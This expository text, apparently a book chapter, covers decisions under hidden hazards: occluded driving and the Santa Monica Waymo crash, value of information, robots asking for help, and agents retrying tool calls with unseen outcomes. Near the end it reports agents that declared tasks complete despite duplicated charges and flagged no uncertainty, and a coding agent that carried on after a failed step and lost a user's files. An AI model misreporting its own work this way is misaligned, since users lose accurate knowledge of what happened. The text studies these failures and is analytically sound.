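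A planner can also look safer only because it drives slowly everywhere. *OnCue* (2026), a benchmark built on driving scenes with hidden hazards, controls for this. It compares a planner that slows near parked vehicles and crossing lanes with one that cuts its desired speed to 30% everywhere. The 30% figure was set so that both planners typically cover the same distance in four seconds when no hazard appears. When the test reveals the hidden objects, the planner that slows near blind spots hits them as often as the ordinary version. Any advantage it has when the objects are hidden must therefore come from how it treats blind spots. A developer who reports fewer collisions without such a comparison hasn't shown that the car slows down in the right places.

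### The Santa Monica collision

The Santa Monica crash of 23 January 2026 raises the same question about a real car. According to the NTSB, a Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school at about 8:30 a.m. and was empty. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph beside a queue of five stopped vehicles. The weather was clear and the road was dry. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle and crossed behind a Chevrolet Suburban, and the Waymo hit her near its front right headlight.

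The child fell, then walked to the kerb and didn't need an ambulance. A remote assistant in Michigan called 911. The limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet (12 m) away. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reports that the Suburban was double-parked and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

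Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company's model estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so by these figures the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy that the human driver would have. Wessling (2026), in *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child*, notes that the comparison is hard to verify because Waymo hasn't released a video.

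The model, called NIEON, represents the reactions of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data* (Kusano et al., 2023) describes this as a standard that real drivers cannot reach, because everyone looks away sometimes. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon et al., 2026) reports simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes in which, across 16 conflicts, the Waymo software removed 93% of the serious injury risk, compared with 84% for NIEON.

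But NIEON starts from the situation in which the hazard appears. Koopman objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that it leaves out whether the car should have been more careful before the child was visible. He also told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route. He pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

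A rough calculation from Waymo's numbers supports him. With constant braking over a fixed distance, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount whatever its starting speed. Here that drop is at least 17² − 6² = 253, so a car that began braking at the same place at 15.9 mph or less would have stopped before the point of impact. Waymo's modelled human, braking equally hard but reacting later, would have stopped in time from about 12 mph, and so would have done better than the Waymo did at 17. The speeds are rounded and the child was moving, so the calculation shows how much the approach speed mattered but can't establish exactly what would have happened.

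It also doesn't establish that 17 mph was careless. The car was well below the limit, though it had just turned from a stop sign and may still have been accelerating. The break-even calculation is one way to judge whether it should have slowed. If one in 50 million approaches on an ordinary street leads to such an event, keeping speed is justified under the earlier assumptions. Slowing becomes worthwhile once the surroundings make the event more than five times as likely, and a crowd of children between stopped cars could easily do that. The car had just stopped at the school, so evidence of the higher risk was available before the child came into view.

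NHTSA is examining this part of the drive in investigation PE26001, which covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The agency will look at how the software is meant to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, whether it keeps to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB is still determining the probable cause, and neither agency had published a conclusion by early December 2026. A separate recall query, which Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported in November, concerns school buses. NHTSA is also evaluating a petition, described in its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis break school-zone speed limits.

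Waymo has since moved towards measuring the approach as well. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a reference driver called ReD, which it says can model how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids entering a conflict. In the research behind ReD, Schumann and colleagues tested the model against human behaviour in three situations: a braking car ahead, an oncoming car crossing the line, and a car failing to give way at a junction. None involved a hidden pedestrian, so the tests don't show how slowly a careful driver would have passed the queue on 24th Street.

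## Looking, checking or asking before acting

In the break-even calculation for the row of parked cars, the chance of a hidden child was fixed. A system can often improve its estimate before acting by moving to a better viewpoint, moving whatever blocks the view, or asking a person. Each of these takes time or effort, so the system has to work out whether a better estimate is worth it.

### The value of information

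The *value of information* is how much better a decision turns out, on average, if the system can make an observation first. If $U(a,s)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$, and $o$ is a possible result of the observation, then

$$\text{VoI} = \sum_o P(o)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,s)\mid o] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,s)]$$

In the first term, the system chooses its best action after seeing each possible result, and in the second it chooses without looking. *Value of Information* (2026) uses the idea to decide when a language-model agent should question its user, and credits it to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966).

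Suppose a robot flattens used boxes for recycling. Flattening a box gains 20, but also loses 1,000 if something needed is still inside. The probability of that is 0.05, and the robot can't undo the damage. It can also leave the box alone, or check inside first, which loses 1.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the box alone | | 0 |
| Flatten it without looking | 20 − 0.05 × 1,000 | −30 |
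| Check perfectly, flatten if empty | 0.95 × 20 − 1 | 18 |
| Use a check that misses a fifth of the bad cases | 0.95 × 20 − 0.01 × 980 − 1 | 8.2 |

In the last row, the check has a detection probability $d$ of 0.8. It misses the contents of 1% of all boxes, and flattening each of those boxes causes a net loss of 980. Without a check, the robot's best choice is to leave the box alone, so the perfect check is worth 19 before subtracting its cost. Comparing it with flattening the box without checking would overstate its value as 49.

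Information is useful only if it could change the action. The robot should flatten a box when the probability that it has contents is below 20/1,000, or 2%. If the imperfect check finds nothing, that probability falls to about 1%, so the robot can go ahead. If the check missed more than 39% of boxes with contents, the probability would stay above 2% even when the check found nothing. The robot should then leave the box alone whatever the result, so checking would be pointless.

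A perfect check with a penalty of 1 also stops being worthwhile when the robot is already nearly sure. Without looking, it should flatten the box if the chance that something is inside is below about 0.1%, and leave the box alone if the chance is above 95%. A rule of asking whenever the system is uncertain doesn't account for this. *Value of Information* criticises methods that measure only uncertainty because they don't directly account for what is at stake.

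### Moving to see

*Active perception* means choosing movements partly for what they will reveal. A driver does this by edging out at a junction. Suppose a parked truck's corner is 2 m to the side of a car's sensor and $c$ metres ahead of it, and the crossing lane starts 3 m beyond the corner. The sensor can see $2(c+3)/c$ metres along the near edge of that lane:

| Sensor's distance behind the corner | View along the lane |
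|---|---|
| 3 m | 4 m |
| 1 m | 8 m |
| 0.5 m | 14 m |
| 0.2 m | 32 m |

If hidden traffic moves at 15 m/s and the car needs two seconds to cross, it must see 30 m of clear lane. It can see that far only from the last position, after creeping forward 2.8 m. If the bonnet extends 2 m in front of the sensor, the front of the car is still 1.2 m short of the lane at that point. A planner that uses only the current view has no basis for creeping forward, because the crossing looks unsafe from where the car is.

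*Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) models driving around occlusions as a pursuit game, in which a hidden vehicle, the pursuer, tries to hit the car. While the pursuer is hidden, the car has to commit to a path without information about the pursuer's position. Once the pursuer comes into view, the car can react to it. The pursuer therefore wins only if it is already too close for the car to avoid a collision when it comes into view.

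This gives a test for any planned path. Let $\mathcal{H}(t)$ be every state that the pursuer could have reached by time $t$ without being seen, and let $\mathcal{D}(t)$ be the *danger zone*, every pursuer state from which the car could no longer escape. Zhang and Fisac prove that the car can stay safe exactly when it has a path that avoids the known obstacles and satisfies

$$\mathcal{H}(t) \cap \mathcal{D}(t) = \emptyset \quad \text{for all } t$$

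Here the car may brake for a hidden vehicle that appears early and accelerate away from one that appears late. Only one of those futures will happen, so the car does not need a single fixed fallback that avoids every place hidden traffic could reach. This makes the danger zone smaller, and the car can move forward in places where a planner with a fixed fallback would wait.

They compared this method in a driving simulator with a stricter planner, which avoided every place hidden traffic could reach at any time in its planning period. At a T-junction partly hidden by parked trucks, the stricter planner stopped and never crossed. The new planner slowed down on the approach. When a hidden vehicle came into view late, the car accelerated and crossed ahead of it. When the vehicle appeared earlier, the car stopped, let it pass, crept forward and then crossed.

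The second comparison involved overtaking a truck on a two-way road. The stricter planner stayed behind the truck. The new planner dropped back to see past it, moved into the oncoming lane, and stayed able to return until it could see that it had room to finish. In another run, an oncoming vehicle appeared sooner and the car abandoned the manoeuvre. The new planner planned 7.5 seconds ahead and aimed to get as far as possible, which made dropping back a little for a better view worthwhile even without a separate reward for seeing more.

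The proof assumes that the car detects everything in its line of sight, and the tests took the positions of visible vehicles directly from the simulator. The method plans reactions to only one hidden vehicle at a time. If there could be others, it has to avoid everywhere they could reach, which makes it drive more cautiously, closer to how the stricter planner drives.

### Moving objects out of the way

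A robot reaching into a crowded shelf may have no viewpoint that shows what is at the back. Raj and Xiao (2026), in *SCOUT*, present a planner that decides which objects to move so that the robot can see and reach a hidden one. It works as follows:

1. The robot takes a few colour and depth images from in front of the shelf. A neural network estimates the position, size and probability of existence of each object, including up to 16 that no camera can see.
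2. The software works out which objects block the target and how much free space surrounds them.
3. A language model suggests objects to move and a direction for each. Simple geometric rules add further candidates in case the model overlooks a useful move.
4. A second network predicts what each move would do. The planner searches two moves ahead, rewarding moves that make the target easier to see and reach and penalising impossible ones.
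5. The robot makes the best first move and plans again. It stops when it predicts success or has made 12 moves.

On simulated shelves of 8 to 16 objects, SCOUT succeeded in 80.8% of runs. The strongest alternative, a version of SCOUT with a different network for predicting the effects of moves, succeeded in 72.8%. Two general-purpose robot models succeeded in 55.5% and 52.3%, but Raj and Xiao had to adapt them to SCOUT's list of moves, so those figures don't measure how well the models would do with their own controls. On a real Boston Dynamics Spot robot, SCOUT succeeded in 12 of 20 trials. Three of the eight failures came from physical problems such as slipping, three from errors in perceiving or reconstructing the scene, and two from wrong predictions about a move.

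In the main simulation, the robot took images only at the start and relied on its predictions after that. When it looked again after every move, its success rate rose to 86.3%, close to the 87.8% it achieved when given the true initial layout. The share of runs that failed because of an error about hidden objects fell from 7.6% to 3.3%. But the average run took 24.2 seconds instead of 10.4, or about four minutes of extra robot time for each additional success. That extra time may not be worthwhile in a warehouse where a failed attempt wastes a few seconds, but it would be if a failure meant a broken bottle. The standard errors on the success rates are 3 to 3.5 percentage points, so the actual time per additional success could be quite different.

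### Asking a person

Sometimes an instruction leaves out information the system needs. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, a camera can't show which one they meant. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot run by a language model should ask. It relies on *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one.

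Before deployment, the developer collects example scenarios (400 in the experiments) and labels the correct next step in each. The language model lists four possible steps for each scenario, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns each option a probability $\hat f$. The scenario's score is $1 - \hat f(\text{correct option})$, so it is high when the model gave the correct option a low probability.

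Suppose the developer wants the robot to succeed at least 85% of the time. The software sorts the 400 scores and takes the 341st smallest, because 0.85 × 401 rounds up to 341. Call this score $\hat q$. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with

$$\hat f(y) \ge 1 - \hat q$$

If $\hat q$ is 0.8, the robot keeps every option the model gives a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives 55% to the plastic bowl and 35% to the metal one, the robot keeps both and asks. If the model gives 90% to the plastic bowl, the robot keeps only that option and acts.

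The guarantee requires the new scenario to come from the same source as the examples. The scenario's score is then equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking, so it falls within the first 341 at least 85% of the time. Whenever it does, the set includes the right option. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, though a worse model produces larger sets, so the robot asks more often. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each example by the correct step in which the model had the least confidence, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

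A robot arm sorting toy food, with a target success rate of 75%, succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. With a simpler rule, tuned so that the arm planned equally well, it asked at 72% of steps and in every trial.

KnowNo guarantees only an average success rate across scenarios. If 5% of them contain an unusual danger, the robot could fail in all of those and still meet an 85% target. The guarantee also doesn't apply to a kitchen that differs from the ones in the examples.

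Ren and colleagues also assume that the text given to the language model lists every relevant object, that the robot can carry out the chosen step, and that the person answers correctly. The first assumption matters most for known blind spots. If a metal fork is out of sight in the plastic bowl, the model may still assign high confidence to choosing that bowl, and the robot won't ask for help. KnowNo detects uncertainty only among the options the model has generated, so a builder has to mention the unseen area in the text for it to affect the decision.

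### Work that builds on KnowNo

Later researchers have tried to relax these assumptions. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to the map that a robot builds from its sensors. The robot can then keep its distance from uncertain objects and complete its task at a chosen success rate, without a model of the sensors' errors. According to *CovNav* (2026), Ren and colleagues later used the size of the prediction set to decide when a robot should explore further before answering a question, so the same calculation can prompt a robot to look instead of ask.

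The robot in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) first uses its own tools, for example to compare objects' sizes and distances. It then asks a person which of the remaining unknown objects it can pass. Each interaction carries a fixed penalty, plus a further penalty for each object. *CoFineLLM* (2025) instead retrains the language model to produce smaller prediction sets, and reports that the robot needs help less often.

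A robot may also know what the person wants and be unable to do it. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a robot predicts the results of ten possible movements, describes each in words, and has a vision-language model choose among them or reject them all. If one movement remains in the prediction set, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and learns from the correction. In a cup-placing task, people had to help for 6% of the robot's steps on average, compared with 10% when they watched and stepped in when they chose.

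Yuan and colleagues found that the model's raw judgments were overconfident. The instruction in one case was to put a block in the hole on the person's dominant-hand side. When every imagined movement put the block in the right-hand hole, the model tended to choose that hole, even though the person might be left-handed. Asking the model to reason step by step often made it treat nearly every case as ambiguous and ask a question close to 100% of the time. It did better when the software first had it list what the person might want and then judged each movement against each possibility.

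*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee about whether the whole task succeeds. The robot estimates how far its next movement is from what an expert would do, and asks for help when the estimate exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer tries many values on complete practice runs, keeps those with convincingly few failures, and picks the one that makes the robot ask least often.

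This method met its target success rate in 11 of 12 simulated settings, though the targets were only 35% to 80%. With one of the three robot models tested, average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0% when the robot asked at 49% of steps. Asking equally often at random moments gave 65.5%, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right moments. The robot also stores the expert's corrections and consults them later, which changes how it behaves. The old threshold's guarantee then no longer holds, so the developer has to recalibrate.

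Changes in the surroundings can also break the calibration. *SAFECAST* (2026) alters the data used to train and calibrate a failure detector so that the detector stays reliable when the images or instructions differ from those in the original set.

### Whether language-model agents choose to check

A software agent can usually check something before it acts, and after a timeout it can often query what happened, but it may not do either. In Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's grid game, an agent can use energy to widen its view for one step or to resolve unknown cells.

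The four stronger models used these actions mostly in their first few steps and then almost stopped, even though an early scan soon went out of date. The conditions changed every 25 steps, the game moved the agent to another cell every 50, and hazards could spread at any time. The fifth model, Qwen3, hardly checked. It spent its energy interacting with cells whose effects it didn't know, and won one of its 150 games.

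More checking didn't always lead to more wins. GPT-5 mini checked the most of the five models and finished its successful games in the fewest steps at every grid size, but it won only 22% to 34% of games and was never the most successful model. The step counts leave out failed games, so GPT-5 mini may look efficient partly because it won the easier ones. The models stopped checking while their surroundings kept changing, but the study doesn't show how many games they lost as a result or how much checking would have been best.

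*ACCORD* (2026) gives more direct evidence that skipped checks cause failures. It examined 30 failed runs on each of two benchmarks, one with household tasks described in text and the other with tasks in everyday apps. In 8 of the household failures and 11 of the app failures, the agent acted before it had the information it needed. In one common pattern, the agent completed part of a task with the functions it already knew and never looked for others that the task also required. These counts cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often agents skip a check and still succeed.

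Training may encourage agents to act without checking. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) notes that developers usually optimise agents to finish in as few interactions as possible, and finds that too little exploration limits their understanding of an environment more than poor memory does. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) proposes that an agent should judge whether its evidence is ready before it acts. To judge this well, the agent needs a sound estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reports that calibrated probabilities are key to getting agents to judge when exploring is worthwhile. In the box example, an agent that thought one box in two thousand had something in it, when the true figure was one in twenty, would skip the check and lose 30 per box on average.

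### Checks that give false assurance

**Checks with the same blind spot.** Suppose the robot checks the box twice, and each check misses a fifth of the bad cases. If the two checks miss different things independently, the second raises the plan's value from 8.2 to about 15.1. If both miss the same items, the value falls to 7.2, because the second check takes effort but adds no information. Weighing the box might reveal a watch under the packing paper that a second photograph would miss.

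SCOUT uses the same reconstruction to plan and to check whether it has succeeded. In 7.0% of simulated runs, it predicted success although the task had failed. Yuan and colleagues warn that language models used as verifiers tend to accept plausible but wrong actions. Their guarantee also assumes that the descriptions of imagined movements are accurate. If the robot imagines the wrong result, the verifier can't correct it because it has no independent view of the scene.

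The result of a check can go out of date before the robot acts on it. If there is a 1% chance each minute that someone will put something needed into an empty box, a perfect check is worth 18 with no wait but 8.5 after a one-minute wait. After two minutes it is worth −0.9, and the robot would have done better to leave the box alone. To avoid this, the robot can check just before acting, or close the lid so that nothing can change between the check and the action. SCOUT assumes that nobody else touches the shelf while it plans, which is reasonable for a closed cabinet but not for a shop.

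**Asking helps less when people approve without looking.** Suppose the robot sends its owner a photo of each box, and the owner spots the contents whenever they look. If they approve a fifth of the requests without looking, the plan is worth 8.2 again. If they approve more than about 37% that way, asking is worse than leaving every box alone. The owner may not notice the problem, because 95% of the boxes are empty and careless approval is usually right.

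The robot experiments provide little evidence of how often this happens. Ren and colleagues assumed that people would answer faithfully, and Liu and colleagues used another trained model as the "expert" instead of a person, who might get bored. A robot that asks in 92% of trials, as KnowNo's did when sorting food, could easily make a person stop paying attention. Developers can measure this by occasionally sending requests that the person should refuse and counting how many they approve. The same test works for a software agent that needs approval for destructive commands.

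## Tool calls whose outcome the agent cannot see

A software agent can check everything beforehand, get a person's approval, and still not know whether its own action took effect. Suppose an agent asks a payment provider to charge a customer's card $40, and the connection times out. The agent gets the same error in all of these cases:

| What happened | Charges so far | What would finish the job |
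|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived | None | Sending it again |
| The provider made the charge, but its reply got lost | One | Nothing more |
| The request is still in a queue | None yet | Waiting |
| The request covered several customers, and the provider stopped partway | Some of them | Charging only the rest |

The network can also deliver one request twice. The agent then receives an ordinary success message, so it has no error to investigate.

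The usual remedy is a *read-back*, a query the agent sends after an action to check whether the action took effect. If the customer's list of charges includes the $40, the agent can stop. An empty list is weaker evidence, because the query cannot detect a request that is still in a queue ($d$ is 0). Suppose that before the query there was a 50% chance that the request never arrived, 45% that the reply got lost, and 5% that the request was in a queue. An empty list rules out the lost reply, so the chance of a queued request rises to 5/55, or about 9%. If the agent resends the charge now, that is also the chance that it bills the customer twice.

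### Why checking is not enough

Take a case where the original charge goes through 90 seconds after the timeout, and the agent checks after 5 seconds:

| Time after the timeout | If the request never arrived | If the request is in a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | The list of charges is empty | The list of charges is empty |
| 6 s | The agent resends, and the customer pays $40 | The agent resends, and the customer pays $40 |
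| 90 s | Nothing more happens | The original charge goes through, and the customer has now paid $80 |

A cleverer agent with the same tools would have had no more to go on. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that no policy based only on checking can avoid this problem unless it knows how long a request can stay in the queue. Let $\delta$ be the time between the timeout and the original charge, and let $\lambda$ be the time a completed charge takes to appear in the list. The proof has four steps:

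1. If the request never arrived, the only way to finish the job is to send another. A policy that always finishes within some time $T$ must therefore resend by then.
2. If the request is in a queue, every query returns the same answers as if it had never arrived, until the charge goes through and appears in the list.
3. If $\delta > T + \lambda$, that happens only after $T$. The policy has received exactly the same information in both cases, so it resends in both.
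4. The original charge then goes through as well, and the customer pays twice.

An agent that waits ten minutes before resending has the same problem if the original takes eleven. If the provider guarantees that no request takes longer than $\Delta$, the agent can wait for $\Delta + \lambda$ and then trust an empty list. Li notes that few services document such a limit. Without one, the agent has to accept that it can't always finish by itself. It can leave the charge unresolved or ask somebody who can see the provider's queue.

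### Why repeating the same key is enough

An *idempotency key* is a label that the agent sends with a request so that the service carries out the request at most once, however often it arrives. Li's second proposition assumes that the service does this and answers any repeat with the original result. If the service stopped partway through a batch, a repeat must also make it continue from that point. Under these conditions, the agent can resend the request with the same key until it gets an answer.

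The queued original, any duplicate the network delivers, and every retry carry the same key, so at most one of them takes effect. The agent keeps sending the request until the service confirms the action, so at least one does. In the 90-second example, the retry at 6 seconds makes the charge. When the provider reaches the original at 90 seconds, it recognises the key and charges nothing.

The agent has to send the key with the first request. If it adds a key only when it retries after the timeout, the queued original has none, and the provider treats the two requests as separate charges. The retry must keep the same details and arrive before the provider deletes the key.

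### How often agents duplicate an action

Li tested how agents handle these cases with LIMBO, a set of six simulated services for social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Requests could go wrong in twelve ways, including lost replies, misleading server errors, half-finished batches, requests that took effect late and requests that arrived twice. In a typical task, the agent had to bill two or three customers and email the finance team. A program graded each of the 25,930 episodes against a record of what had actually taken effect. A double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it.

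The nine models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Every instruction ended with a request to perform each action exactly once. The table shows how often the agents duplicated an action after each fault. It leaves out GPT-4.1, which completed only part of the tests.

| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The action worked, but the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
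| The action worked, but the service reported an error | 8% | 47% |
| The request was still on its way | 56% | 70% and 71% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% each |

In Li's analysis, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates when an immediate query could show whether a call had taken effect. When an immediate query couldn't show this, the model accounted for only 8%, and the tool's *contract* (what the service promises about repeats, queries and delays) accounted for 81%. In those cases, a builder who wants fewer duplicates therefore gains more from a service with a better contract than from a better model.

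The frontier models usually checked before resending, which protected them from lost replies but not from late requests. Some also waited, but not long enough. Agents waited at least a minute before resending in 123 late-request episodes, and they created a duplicate in all of them. Almost all of these episodes involved services that take a few minutes to list a new action, and the agents counted that delay from the error. For example, an email might go out 90 seconds after the request and take another 120 seconds to appear in the sent folder. If the request times out after 30 seconds and the agent then waits 120 seconds, it checks at 150 seconds, a minute too early.

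A query that misses late actions can be worse than no query. In LIMBO, when an unprotected action took effect despite a fault, frontier models duplicated it 28% of the time if they could read an up-to-date record and 31% if the record lagged. With no way to check, they duplicated only 13%, because they asked a human operator in 87% of those episodes. However, LIMBO's operator could see whether each failed request had taken effect, and a real operator might not be able to.

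The agents' final reports rarely revealed the problem. In the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 episodes that contained a duplicate, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. When the network delivered a request twice, the agent saw only success and had no reason to doubt it. But when a request timed out and the agent retried it without a key, the agent had good reason to warn the user about a possible double charge.

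The wording of the task and the tool descriptions also affected how often agents duplicated actions. When Li removed the sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a query could settle, mostly because of the weaker models. In another set of episodes, removing the notes about delays from the tool descriptions raised duplicates from 22% to 34%. With the same models, results were similar across three commercial *harnesses*, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and a minimal one.

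These percentages describe what agents tend to do after a fault has occurred. LIMBO injected the faults deliberately, so its results don't show how often a real card charge gets stuck in a queue.

### Waiting compared with keys

Li also tested both remedies on late requests. In one version, the original request always took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it. In the other, the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours. Each table cell shows the share of episodes in which every required action happened exactly once, followed by the average simulated time.

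| Strategy | Delay of 90 s | Delay of 40 s to 2 h |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides for itself | 39%, 2.9 min | 34%, 2.8 min |
| Software waits 5 minutes before checking | 99%, 6.2 min | 67%, 6.1 min |
| Software waits an hour before checking | No test | 84%, 49.9 min |
| Every service accepts keys | 91%, 0.9 min | 92%, 0.9 min |

Waiting did best when the delay was short and fixed, where even a two-minute wait reached 99%. But an hour's wait was too short for 18% of the variable delays. Keys worked about equally well in both versions and were much faster.

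Across a wider range of faults, offering keys on every action that wasn't already safe to repeat cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The agents used the keys in 98% of episodes without any extra software. In late-request tests with keys available, agents retried a request with its original key 432 times and never created a duplicate. Another 56 retries followed a first request that had no key, and 68% of these created a duplicate. In two cases an agent invented a new key for the retry, and the action was duplicated both times. A harness could prevent this by creating one key for each intended action and replacing whatever key the model supplies.

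### Software that checks before it retries

A developer who can't change the service can at least put a checking layer between the agent and its tools. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, propose one that works as follows:

1. It sends the request with an idempotency key and passes on any clear success or failure.
2. If the result is unclear, it waits briefly and runs a check written for that task. The check returns "true", "false" or "unknown".
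3. If the answer is "true", it reports success. If the answer is "unknown", it checks again later.
4. If the answer is "false", it resends the request with the same key.

The agent has to check the whole result. If it checks only that an invoice record exists, it will mistake a half-finished action for a complete one when the amount is wrong.

Mansoor and colleagues tested the layer with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite in 300 simulated runs. One task was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, which included a 35% chance of a timeout, the layer cut the share of runs with a duplicate from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second. Successful completions of the first task rose from 64% to 100%. With 25 runs per condition, the reduction in duplicates was statistically significant in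 four of the six combinations of task and fault level.

The comparison makes the layer look better than it is, because the prompt for the ordinary agent told it to retry without checking and to leave out keys. A separate test on the first task compared three versions at the middle fault level. The ordinary agent produced duplicates in about 42% of runs and the full layer in about 28%. A version that checked but never retried did at least as well as the full layer, producing duplicates in about 20% of runs and succeeding in 80%, compared with 72% for the full layer. This suggests that most of the benefit came from not retrying without checking.

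Li reproduced the layer in LIMBO, where agents were free to check for themselves. The layer made no difference to Claude Opus 5.5, which completed every action correctly and exactly once in 77% of episodes either way. The weaker MAI-Code-1.1-Flash improved only from 59% to 62%. A stronger version of the layer, which also attached keys where services accepted them and blocked repeats that nobody could verify, raised that model's rate to 76%.

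The stronger version made GPT-6 Sol worse on late requests. After an unclear result, the model was told that the software would check before any identical retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked a human in 3% of episodes instead of 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%, because the check couldn't detect queued requests either. Telling the model only that the outcome was unknown would have been safer.

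Many ordinary software libraries automatically resend failed requests without telling the model, which is risky. In LIMBO, automatic resending cut the share of episodes with no missing or duplicate action from 72% to 50%. Developers should turn it off for any request that creates, sends or charges something, unless the request carries an idempotency key.

### When a retry is justified

An agent that resends the $40 charge without a key may be lucky. If the original never arrived, the customer pays once and the result looks perfect. A benchmark that counts only results would reward the guess. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, instead score whether the agent had grounds to retry:

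$$\text{justified} = \text{protected by a valid key} \;\lor\; \forall w \in W:\; \text{ended}(w) \land \text{no effect}(w)$$

Here $W$ is the set of situations that fit the evidence. Without a key, the agent may retry only if the original attempt has ended without any effect in every one of them. This is the test for a conservative action, applied to retries. After a timeout and an empty list, three situations remain, and each choice leads to a definite number of charges:

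| Choice | Original failed | Original still running | Original worked but isn't listed yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resend with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resend without it | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Leave it unresolved | 0 | 1 | 1 |

RetryBench recorded 1,728 single decisions by four OpenAI models on four software tasks, such as creating an issue or publishing a release. In one study, the prompt explained the rules for keys and supplied the original key, so resending with it was always the right choice. Some versions added a line mentioning a second key that gave no protection. GPT-5.6 Luna's choices depended heavily on how that line described the useless key:

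| Description of the useless key | Luna resent with the right key |
|---|---|
| No second key | 40 of 40 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 |

With the last description, Luna used the useless key 11 times and left the matter unresolved 19 times. The pattern held with three new neutral descriptions and three new phrases such as "Possible recovery key". Luna chose correctly in 113 of 120 decisions with the neutral descriptions, but in only 27 of 120 with the other phrases. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time in the original study.

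In a second study, models had no key and little information about the service. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list of options. The order of the options doesn't affect whether a customer has paid, so testers should vary both the order and the wording before trusting a model's retry decisions.

Liu and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning and limited the length of their answers, so Luna might do better under normal settings. A test of single decisions may also miss what happens in longer tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol left the outcome unresolved all 128 times in one single-decision test but duplicated actions in 65% of LIMBO's late-request episodes, although the tasks and settings differed too much for a direct comparison. Still, a developer can have ordinary code store and attach the key instead of relying on the model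 to choose it.

### The Gemini CLI file loss

An agent can also do damage by assuming that one step worked and building the next on it. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new folder. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), which draws on Gupta's account, the agent correctly said that it couldn't rename the folder it was in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.

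By Gupta's account, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. It issued the commands to move the files, then couldn't find them when Gupta asked it to undo the change. Its last message included "I have failed you completely and catastrophically". Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, which excerpts Mashable's report, adds that Gupta isn't a developer. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* links to Gupta's report of the loss in Google's public issue tracker.

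The exact cause is uncertain. Gupta argues that when the destination doesn't exist, the Windows "move" command renames the file instead. Each file would then have taken the same name and overwritten the one before, leaving only the last. But Gupta knew little about Windows commands and wrote the analysis with an AI's help. Programmers disputed it on Hacker News, in a discussion that the site frontpage reproduces. One pointed out that Windows doesn't allow several files to be moved into a single file. Another noted that the output didn't show the file that should have been left if Gupta were right.

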